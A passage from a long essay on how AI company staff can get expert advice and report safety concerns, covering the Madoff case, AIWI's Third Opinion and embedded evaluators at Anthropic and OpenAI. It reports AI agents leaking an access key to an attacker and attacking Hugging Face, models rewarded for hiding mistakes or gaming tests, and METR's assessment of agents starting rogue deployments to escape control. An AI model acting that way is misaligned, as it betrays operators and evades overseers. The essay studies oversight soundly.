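Kotz found that several private firms had looked at the same warning signs as the SEC and decided not to invest with Madoff, even though they had no authority to demand records. The SEC's examinations made things worse, because Madoff told hesitant investors about them and the lack of findings reassured people. An AI company could similarly cite an incompetent outside review as evidence that a concern was baseless.

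Kotz found no evidence that corruption or pressure from senior officials had affected the SEC's work. In *Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, Markopolos (2009) agreed and blamed "systemic and structural incompetence". He urged the SEC to hire people with more than ten years of industry experience and pay them industry rates. *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* reports his view that a team of lawyers sent to examine derivatives, the class of contracts that includes options, would never find a fraud.

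Kotz's own inquiry was much more thorough. Two days after receiving the request, his office ordered every SEC employee to preserve their records on Madoff. It searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. Kotz also asked Markopolos for his copies of the case documents to check what the SEC was giving him.

In September 2009, Kotz was considering a rule that someone experienced in the subject must review a tip before the SEC drops it. In the triage example, an expert who reread the 67 reports the lay reader rejected would recover three or all four of the serious ones, but would also raise about six more false alarms. Kotz also wanted in-depth interviews with the sources of credible complaints, and a record of who had decided not to act and why.

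The Madoff case shows how a detailed and correct report can fail when the recipient has the legal power to act on it but lacks the competence to use that power. It is one notorious failure, so it can't show how often non-specialists mishandle good tips. It is also easier to see which warnings mattered after Madoff confessed.

### An unsettled science

The SEC could have caught Madoff by checking whether his trades existed, but many AI concerns have no equivalent check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says even that is generous. Cotra worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but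 it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to game the tests.

Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims, because the companies' claims are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing new evidence and to publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell good evaluators from bad ones.

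Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes basing assessments on verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. The two positions are closer than they seem, since a company could be asked to make its claims precise enough to check, but they differ on what evaluators can usefully do now.

Cotra's objection applies less to many staff concerns than to a company's claim that its overall risk is low. "The team gave the model one hour" is a precise claim that an expert can check against the test logs, but "This model would resist shutdown if it had the chance" is as hard to verify as anything the company says. The expert should tell the engineer which kind of claim they are making, and may have to say that nobody knows how to test it.

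Cotra's call for openness is also harder to follow when the evidence comes from a worker. Publishing the transcripts behind a finding lets other scientists check it, but may let the company work out who had seen them. A recipient might have to publish a weaker case to protect the source.

Journalists have reported similar doubts elsewhere in the field. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier AI company. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes open questions about the state of the science and the independence of the people practising it.

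Expertise also goes out of date quickly. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. METR said in a job advertisement that this measure was close to saturation, meaning that the best models were nearing its upper limit. METR expected to start using a replacement within 6 to 18 months. The expertise of a panel appointed two years ago may be in tests that no longer distinguish one model from another.

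### Too few evaluators

*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff a strong system of independent oversight, such as the one proposed in Massachusetts. That proposal would give outside auditors early access to models and the power to question companies. Training more people may take longer than many expect.

A body that only received staff concerns would need far fewer people than a system of regular audits, but it would recruit from the same small group, who can also work for the AI companies. In late summer 2026, METR advertised for a cyberforensics specialist at $402,048 to $578,583 a year, according to Ottenheimer, who thought the sum absurd. A small whistleblower charity probably couldn't pay that much, but METR can because it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

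The advertisement appeared within days of METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. Ottenheimer treats it as evidence that METR had taken on forensic work without enough forensic skill. METR might equally have been preparing for more investigations. Either way, METR, one of the field's leading evaluators, was still looking for investigative expertise that a recipient of staff concerns would need from the start.

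### Keeping secrets

An engineer who writes to an outside body has to trust it to keep information confidential and its computers secure. METR has described its arrangements for both in unusual detail. As of February 2026, it sorted information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within METR. Staff referred to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone knew which model they meant. Only the researchers evaluating a model could see its outputs.

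New staff at METR practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing meeting title on a room-booking screen. If staff say they don't have access to one company's model but decline to answer about another's, a listener can infer that they have access to the second. For the same reason, a body that receives reports should refuse to say whether it has heard from anyone at a given company, even when it hasn't.

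These arrangements did not prevent two security incidents within the next three months, which METR (2026) later described as near-misses. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written largely by AI. A bug silently switched off the app's login check, leaving the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app and asked one of the agents for its access key to a model developer's service, and the agent provided it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits that the developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because it often runs very large experiments and the free credits had no spending limit.

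In early May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to access frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords. Around the same time, METR's public website for viewing test transcripts had a flaw that could have exposed unpublished data. The database behind it was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had accidentally included data from restricted models. METR took the vulnerable feature offline, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher eventually found the flaw and told METR.

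METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems, and paid outside specialists to attack its defences. It deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing account that other organisations can learn from. Frontier AI companies have suffered breaches too, so the incidents don't show that METR is less secure than those companies.

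The two incidents show how an engineer's confidential report could leak from a careful organisation. The first began on a personal server outside METR's own systems, and the second involved sensitive files in a place meant for harmless ones. METR held a SOC 2 Type I security certificate, but that audit examines how an organisation has designed its controls at a single point in time, not whether everyone follows them for the rest of the year.

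METR's rules are also designed mainly to keep AI companies' information from outsiders, whereas a worried engineer needs to keep information from the company. Evaluators talk to the companies constantly. METR alerted the developer whose credits the attacker had stolen, and showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publishing it. Both steps were reasonable, but a recipient of staff concerns would need a separate mailbox, separate storage and a short list of people with access, none of whom should deal with the company concerned in their ordinary work.

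### Staff, panels and contractors

A recipient can employ experts, keep a panel on call or hire evaluators for particular cases.

In-house technical staff can read every report as it arrives, whereas a lay reader may discard the best ones. They also learn from earlier cases and limit the number of people who know a source's name. But they are expensive, and a small team can't include a specialist in every field. Their knowledge may also become outdated if they stop testing models themselves.

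A panel gives a recipient access to experts it might need only twice a year, such as virologists or chip security specialists. It works best when the question can be separated from the person who raised it. A virologist doesn't need to know which company's model produced a set of instructions to judge whether they would work. Questions about training are harder to disguise, because a panellist who knows the industry may recognise the company from its methods, and may have worked there or have friends who do.

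A panel also can't help people who don't know what to ask or who ignore the answer, as the SEC's investigators ignored the NASD official.

Contracted evaluators bring their own tools and can carry out a long technical inquiry. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* describes how the Inspector General hired FTI Consulting to assess the agency's examinations of Madoff. FTI repeated parts of the examinations and concluded that one letter, which the examiners had drafted but never sent, would have produced enough data to reveal the fraud. In AI, METR already provides technical help to the European AI Office. FTI worked with records that the Inspector General could obtain for it, but an AI evaluator often depends on the company for access to the model and may also rely on it for future work or free computing.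 The recipient therefore has to check for conflicts of interest before sharing a report with an evaluator.

A small recipient should probably first hire an experienced investigator and a technical generalist who has recently tested frontier models, and have a lawyer available from the start. The generalist would read every report before anyone rejects it, and the investigator would interview the engineer. They could then send narrow questions to a panel, with names and identifying details removed. They could hire an evaluator only when a case needed new tests and someone had the power or permission to arrange access.

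## Can an engineer get expert advice before reporting?

An engineer who has seen something odd may not know whether to report it. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years on its technical staff, wanted people in this position to be able to get feedback from a neutral expert before taking any formal step. MIT Technology Review's *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024) built on his idea by proposing a hotline for AI workers.

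The same month, Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a Senate subcommittee that insiders needed "a clear point of contact" and legal protection. He also said that, for long periods, security gaps at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An engineer who noticed such a gap could ask an adviser how AI companies normally restrict access to their models, without revealing the gap at their own company.

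Many insiders seem to want this kind of help. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI's founder, Koch, said that about half of the frontier AI company staff who answered an AIWI survey had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks. The figure is only a rough guide because AIWI found respondents partly through its own network. Koch added that a senior member of one company's safety staff had called uncertainty about judging risks an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower.

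### Asking friends

Without an advice service, people ask whoever they know. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI as an outside volunteer in late 2022. OpenAI gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse prohibited requests, but they found its refusals trivially easy to get round. Labenz asked whether OpenAI had a launch date or a safety standard to meet first, but staff wouldn't tell him.

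Labenz described what he had seen to friends who worked on AI safety. They found it concerning, and one suggested going to OpenAI's board. After he spoke to a board member, OpenAI removed him from the testing programme on the grounds that he had talked to outsiders. Labenz thinks the advice benefited OpenAI, because on his own he might have gone to the press. He also thinks that if he had used a confidential service, OpenAI would not have had the reason it gave for removing him. This is his own account, and he has since donated to AIWI and helped it raise money.

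### How Third Opinion works

AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched its free advice service, Third Opinion, in late 2024. AIWI staff developed the idea with a former employee of a frontier AI company. According to *Launching Third Opinion*, the service helps people work out whether a concern is well founded and does not accept confidential information.

Under the procedure in AIWI's *Third Opinion*, the engineer first writes a question that doesn't reveal confidential information, who they are or where they work. They submit it through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The server that receives it runs GlobaLeaks, open-source software that newsrooms also use for anonymous tips. The server issues login details but stores no email address, so the engineer has to keep logging in to check for a reply.

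AIWI's staff then arrange an anonymous call, with the engineer's camera off and no real names, to improve the question. AIWI gives the invented example of Tom, an engineer whose company doesn't publish its test results. Tom first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" Staff help him ask instead what should determine whether a company publishes such results, when it should hold them back, and what leading companies have done.

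The engineer and the staff choose the experts together. Tom suggests two researchers whose work he knows, and the staff add a third. AIWI does not have a ready-made panel for every subject and recruits people for each question. The experts may be academics, independent researchers or lawyers, but must have no meaningful involvement with the engineer's organisation. Before they see the question, they agree to keep the exchange confidential.

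By default, the engineer doesn't learn the experts' names, but can refuse to let any expert see the question without first being named. AIWI asks only what type of organisation the engineer works for, so its staff may not know which company's former employees or grant holders to exclude. An engineer worried about a conflict of interest should therefore insist on knowing the experts' names.

The engineer receives written opinions and can send follow-up questions through AIWI. In Tom's case, the opinions arrive over three weeks. If time allows and everyone agrees, the experts can also hold a Delphi round, in which they typically answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. Tom uses what he learns to argue for a better policy inside his company. AIWI promises not to act without the engineer's consent and deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity. It does not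 guarantee that it will find an expert, that the expert will be right, or that the engineer will stay anonymous.

AIWI does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used Third Opinion or what happened to them. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) still listed the service among AIWI's resources in July 2026. A low number of users wouldn't prove that the service had failed, since Koch expects perhaps dozens of highly critical cases in the coming years. But AIWI asks AI companies to publish how many reports they receive, how quickly they respond and how satisfied the people who reported are. It could publish the same figures about itself each year, rounded to protect the people who sought advice.

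### What a lawyer adds

An engineer can tell a lawyer the facts that a technical adviser has to avoid hearing, because legal privilege generally prevents a court from forcing a lawyer to reveal what a client said when seeking legal advice. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support groups, warns people not to describe their concern when asking AIWI for a referral, because the conversation isn't privileged. *Launching Third Opinion* acknowledges that a court might compel AIWI to hand over any conversation it hasn't yet deleted.

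Lawyers also notice things that engineers miss. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution about a Google employee who raised concerns about research misconduct, lost their job and eventually reached a settlement. The employee had happened to use a word in internal emails, "fraud" as Koch remembered it, that helped bring them under whistleblower law. A lawyer could have told them beforehand that the wording mattered.

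Specialist help is often free. According to AIWI's profile of Psst, one of the groups in the directory, people should make contact as early as possible, because risks are easier to reduce then. Psst has lawyers qualified in California, New York and Washington, DC. Protect advises people in the UK, and Whistleblower-Netzwerk, the German charity that hosts AIWI, offers free legal advice in Germany.

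But insiders told Koch that they doubted a lawyer would understand a technical problem. So if an engineer is still worried after hearing the experts' opinions, AIWI finds a lawyer and, where the law permits, brings the same experts into the case under legal privilege. AIWI lists Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, as willing to work this way.

In the United States, privilege generally covers an expert only if the lawyer needs that person's help to give legal advice. The lawyer should therefore engage the expert and decide what to show them, rather than have the engineer bring a knowledgeable friend. If the lawyer engages the expert who answered the engineer's anonymous question, that expert may learn who asked it, so the engineer should be able to choose someone new.

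An engineer with a general question can reasonably start with Third Opinion. If the question makes sense only with confidential details, they should start with a lawyer.

### Vague questions

Removing secrets from a question can also remove what an expert needs to answer it. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. Third Opinion excludes both, so its experts can't see many details that would be useless to a competitor but important for judging safety.

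Suppose an engineer finds that faulty scoring code has rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. If they ask an expert whether such a fault is dangerous, the expert can say little more than that it depends. AIWI suggests asking instead which signs "would warrant immediate escalation". The expert might reply that the fault is serious if it affected a large share of training, or if the model still hides mistakes when tested with corrected code. The engineer can then check the company's records for these signs without showing the records to anyone.

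This approach works when the engineer can recognise the signs, but not when an expert has to read a particular transcript to interpret it. The engineer could sometimes reproduce the behaviour in a publicly available model and send that transcript instead, as long as the method isn't secret. Otherwise, the service should quickly tell the engineer that it can't answer without the details and refer them to a lawyer. A vague answer would waste time and might sound like reassurance.

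An engineer may not have time to wait for expert advice. Third Opinion can take several weeks, though its staff try to go faster when necessary, and a company may launch a model within days. A hotline could respond sooner, but the person answering would rarely be a specialist in the caller's problem. A generalist could still help with urgent questions, at least by telling the caller which facts to establish first and which lawyer to call.

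### Unchecked facts

An adviser hears only the engineer's side of the story, and the engineer may not know all the facts. Labenz's friends could judge only what he told them, and OpenAI had kept some information from him. A few weeks after his removal, OpenAI released ChatGPT with better controls than he had seen in testing. He concluded that the company had better answers to his questions than it had been willing to give, and that his impression had been much worse than the reality. His complaint about how OpenAI treated its testers may still have been fair.

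Experts can allow for missing facts by giving conditional answers. For example, an expert might say that a weak filter is alarming if it is the only safeguard, but less so if the company has tested a second one. The engineer can then ask colleagues whether a tested second safeguard exists. The expert shouldn't encourage the engineer to search files they have no reason to open, and nobody should later present the expert's opinion as confirmation that the concern was true.

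Psst deals with uncertainty differently, by keeping each report unreadable until enough others about the same company and subject have arrived. *Selfhood in the Shadows*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, describes the "digital safe" that the lab helped design for Psst. The safe checks that a person works at the organisation they are reporting on, lets them stay anonymous, and stores their report in encrypted form.

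Several matching reports make it less likely that a concern comes from one person misreading a graph. They don't prove the claim, because colleagues can share a misunderstanding, especially if they heard it from each other. The safe also works poorly when only one engineer has noticed a danger. A matching report may never come, so that engineer needs advice that doesn't depend on one.

### Guessing who asked

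Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide work closely enough with frontier AI to see its most serious problems. Encryption can hide an engineer's connection to the server, but the question itself may give them away. If only four people know about a fault in a training run, a question that describes it exactly comes close to identifying the sender. AIWI tells people to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could identify its source. It also recommends that they use a private computer and disguise their writing style with a language model that runs on it.

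The choice of expert can also hint at who the engineer is. A researcher who learns that the engineer asked for them by name might think of the few people at AI companies who follow their work. Staff should therefore approach nominated experts like any others, without disclosing who suggested them. Third Opinion also lets experts use the questions to inform their research, provided they don't reveal where the idea came from. A paper on an obscure fault could still alert the company if it appeared a month later. A safer rule would require experts to wait, or to ask the engineer, before publishing anything closely related.

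Engineers can reveal that they consulted an expert by how they use the advice. If Tom repeats an expert's phrasing in a meeting and the expert later uses the same words in public, a colleague may guess that the two have talked. Tom should put the argument in his own words and, where possible, base it on published sources that anyone at the company could have read.

### False reassurance

Koch welcomes answers that reassure an engineer, and he is probably right to most of the time. But if the expert is wrong, an engineer who would have reported a real danger may stay silent, and nobody else will know they were worried.

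A second opinion reduces this risk. If two experts each miss a real danger 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because people in the same field share assumptions and would be working from the same incomplete question. Experts should answer separately before any Delphi round, and the engineer should see both the original and revised answers, because a lone dissenter could give way to the majority and may be the only one who understood the problem.

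The expert should make clear whether they mean "I see no danger" or "I can't tell from this description", because a tired engineer may be relieved by either. They should also list the developments that should make the engineer ask again, such as the same behaviour appearing in a larger model.

Third Opinion's privacy rules make follow-up difficult. Its staff don't have the engineer's address, so they can't send a reminder, and the engineer has to decide when to look at the problem again. AIWI also deletes conversations after 21 days of inactivity, so it may not recognize the same fault when a second engineer asks about it six months later. AIWI could keep a short, general description of the problem for longer, but only with the engineer's consent, because a court could demand that record too.

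## Can evaluators working inside AI companies receive staff concerns?

Unlike an outside adviser, an evaluator working inside the company may be able to check an engineer's account against the logs the same day, and the engineer doesn't have to take documents out of the building. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let such evaluators work inside their companies.

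In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models, including those still in training, behaved as intended. Amodei compared the plan to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. He promised that Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors. Gyges (2026) quotes and attacks this pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

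*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on September 12 by promising the same kind of access. OpenAI was under pressure at the time because details of its agents' attack on Hugging Face had recently become public.

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), one commitment is to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". On December 3, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). There is still no accepted standard for auditing frontier AI, and the first outsiders to arrive at the companies have been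 evaluators.

### The agreements

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, where the company gave them equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that it can't veto their conclusions.

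OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners with separate assignments: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with those of Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
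|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people for four months | A team that OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, training records, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic says embedded evaluators can speak to employees directly | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI joins in before any substantive talk with others | None in the published terms beyond a point of contact |
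| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes its conclusions without a veto | Two reports, with a restriction on what employees say | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

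METR also has a role at OpenAI, where its first assessment covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run, METR chooses what to look for and can examine training transcripts, monitoring records and saved versions of the model. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitoring systems.

Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

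These assignments limit which concerns an evaluator could act on. An OpenAI engineer worried that a model hides its reasoning from monitors would find Apollo Research working on that question, but one worried about a model helping with biological weapons would find nobody assigned to it. Anthropic has a wider range of partners. It is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

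### What happens to a remark made in conversation

Apollo Research's evaluators can't talk freely with everyone at OpenAI. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches them, they must bring the company in before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't pre-approved.

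An employee who is not on that list therefore cannot report a concern confidentially, because the company finds out that they have approached the evaluator before they can explain the concern. An engineer who feared their manager's reaction would be safer talking to a lawyer.

An engineer on the list can speak more freely, but under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can use information from employee discussions in a report only if OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo Research can "independently establish the finding". If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

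Suppose an engineer whom OpenAI has approved for interviews tells an evaluator that a bug in the scoring code rewarded a new model for hiding its mistakes. The evaluator could ask OpenAI to confirm this in a signed statement. That would be much stronger evidence than an anonymous remark, and a false statement would be hard for OpenAI to explain later. But OpenAI would also learn from the request that someone had disclosed the bug. If it had approved 12 people for interviews and only three of them had worked on the scoring code, it would suspect those three.

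The evaluator could instead look for the bug. As Apollo Research describes the rule, it restricts what Apollo may publish but not what it may investigate, so a remark can still serve as a lead. Apollo has access to relevant training data and to records of changes made during training. If these records show the bug, Apollo's report can describe it without mentioning any conversation. The engineer can help by saying where the evidence is, as well as what it shows.

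OpenAI may be able to detect even this. It supplies the devices and computer systems that Transluce's staff use on site, so it could in principle see which files they open, and it decides whether to grant their requests for more access. An evaluator who suddenly asks for one obscure set of logs may reveal as much as one who asks for an attestation. A careful evaluator would request a broad set of records early and open the important ones among many others.

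Some concerns involve events that nobody recorded. For example, an engineer might say that a manager told the team to stop testing as soon as the model got a passing score. Apollo Research would then have to rely on OpenAI's attestation. A second engineer's memory of the same instruction would presumably not be enough, because it would also come from an employee discussion. If OpenAI declined to attest, readers would learn that it had refused to confirm something, but they might not learn what it was.

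OpenAI has good reasons to want some rule like this. People speculate and joke at work, and a published report could turn a half-remembered comment into an official finding. Without a rule, managers might also warn staff to say nothing to evaluators. But the remark is about OpenAI, which also decides whether to confirm it. An independent person, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could hear both engineers in private and decide whether the evidence was good enough to publish.

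### No announced promise of confidentiality

None of the companies or evaluators appears to have announced a term that lets staff raise concerns with an embedded evaluator in confidence, or one that allows or requires an evaluator to tell a regulator about a danger. The contracts may contain such terms, but staff can't rely on unpublished terms.

Amodei's pledge comes closest to letting evaluators receive staff concerns, since it gives them the job of reporting incidents, but it doesn't specify who would receive the reports. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) likewise says that embedded evaluators can report incidents and speak directly to employees. It also says that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Permission to speak to employees is useful, but it doesn't include a promise to keep what employees say confidential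 from their employer.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can take matters directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of OpenAI's board, and that the committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Disputes over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee.

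This could help an engineer whose warning had stalled at a lower level of the company. If Transluce confirmed the problem in its own work, the evidence would reach the committee without passing through the Compliance team that handles internal reports. The committee might be the only body outside management to see it, because Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. But the committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so an engineer who no longer trusted the company would gain little from this route.

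METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks, and the UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders. Neither relationship means that METR passes on what it hears inside a company, although people could assume that it does. An engineer who wants a regulator to know about a concern therefore has to report it to the regulator directly.

A company could make its embedded evaluators a real channel for staff concerns without giving up its trade secrets. It could announce that any employee may talk to them privately about any safety matter, and that it will neither ask who did so nor punish anyone for it. If the evaluators verified a danger and the board failed to act, the company could also let them report it to a named authority.

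Evaluators might not want to receive staff concerns. Their access depends on the company's cooperation, and managers may become guarded if they suspect that evaluators are collecting complaints. A team of six with a four-month research plan also has little time for interviews about unrelated problems. Someone else from the evaluators' organisation could instead receive the reports and pass on only the technical question.

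Until a company announces such terms, staff are safest talking to an embedded evaluator as part of work their managers have approved, and about records the evaluator already has permission to see. Under OpenAI's rules on confidential information, a disclosure to an evaluator isn't necessarily authorised just because the evaluator has a badge.

### What access has produced so far

METR's recent reports give some idea of what would happen to a staff concern that an evaluator verified. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company,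 asked which non-public facts could be made public, and then wrote a public report that did not need any company's approval.

METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

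The same report describes the concessions METR made. Any company could leave the project before approving the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that the company had left. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public facts, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing facts mattered greatly to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It attributed some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies.

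A serious staff concern would not automatically have conflicted with these rules, since METR would have considered it relevant, but a smaller one backed only by an engineer's word might have. A company that feared what its staff were telling METR could also have withdrawn without the public knowing.

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence several times. In a review published on May 8, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a staff survey about how useful the model was. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic was expected to revise its report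 in response. METR had a reason to put the missing answer in writing, whereas an employee who spotted it might have struggled to get anyone to care.

On October 20, METR published a harsher assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training worked well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to believe the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

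Two more reports followed on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this danger. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for the review.

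The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state that it had relied on redacted evidence, and include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

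Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how a company sped up its research could help competitors do the same, and safety researchers fear a faster race. But the redactions also make METR's reasoning hard to check. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Other scientists who might have interpreted the evidence differently can't see it.

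Despite the redactions, the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR. So a verified staff concern could have consequences even if the public saw only the evaluator's conclusion. The engineer who raised it might have mixed feelings about the redactions, which would keep the evidence from the public but could also remove clues to who had supplied it.

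### METR's independence from Anthropic

If Anthropic can remove the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement of it. Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks they shouldn't. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have a conflict of interest.

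Gyges also examines METR's financial ties to AI companies. He estimates that the free use of models METR accepts from them is worth millions of dollars. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. That programme had received money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits that this is unproven.

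METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority and that it discloses any conflicts it can't remove. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This rule covers gifts from Anthropic's staff, but Gyges's complaint is about Anthropic's investors. Free use of models is harder to avoid, because METR has to run a model to test it. METR could pay the normal price, but its donors' money would then go to the companies it studies.

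Gyges also objects to METR's size. He says it has about 35 employees and doubts that more than a handful of them evaluate models, whereas Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR's website listed 25 technical staff in late November, not counting its leaders. If all six of its people at Anthropic come from that group, one company is using about a quarter of METR's technical staff, and METR has also agreed to work inside OpenAI. Gyges is right that a team this small can't watch everything Anthropic does. But it could investigate a few well-described concerns, and its size would matter less if employees told it where to look.

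Gyges's most practical objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, because the supervisor works for the government. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers. He also thinks Amodei's comparison to banking is misleading enough to undermine proper regulation, and he blames METR for not correcting it.

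METR disclaimed this role well before the 2026 agreements. It said it had never meant to claim that it audited companies or provided meaningful oversight. It also wanted to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the leading labs and would tell people if anything really concerning was happening. An engineer who counts on METR to warn the public is therefore expecting more than METR has promised.

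The published reviews count against the idea that METR merely protects Anthropic. METR could easily have left out the miscounted survey answer, or the view that the models might have crossed a warning threshold. But it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in all of these reviews, possibly because Anthropic was right. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that a danger is high and Anthropic insists that it is low, which is when a worried employee would most need an independent ally.

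An engineer might find it easier to confide in an evaluator they already know and trust, but that evaluator might be just as friendly with the engineer's manager. Before saying anything sensitive, the engineer should ask who else on the evaluator's team will hear it and whether any of them has close friends in the department concerned.

### Other ways to pay for independence

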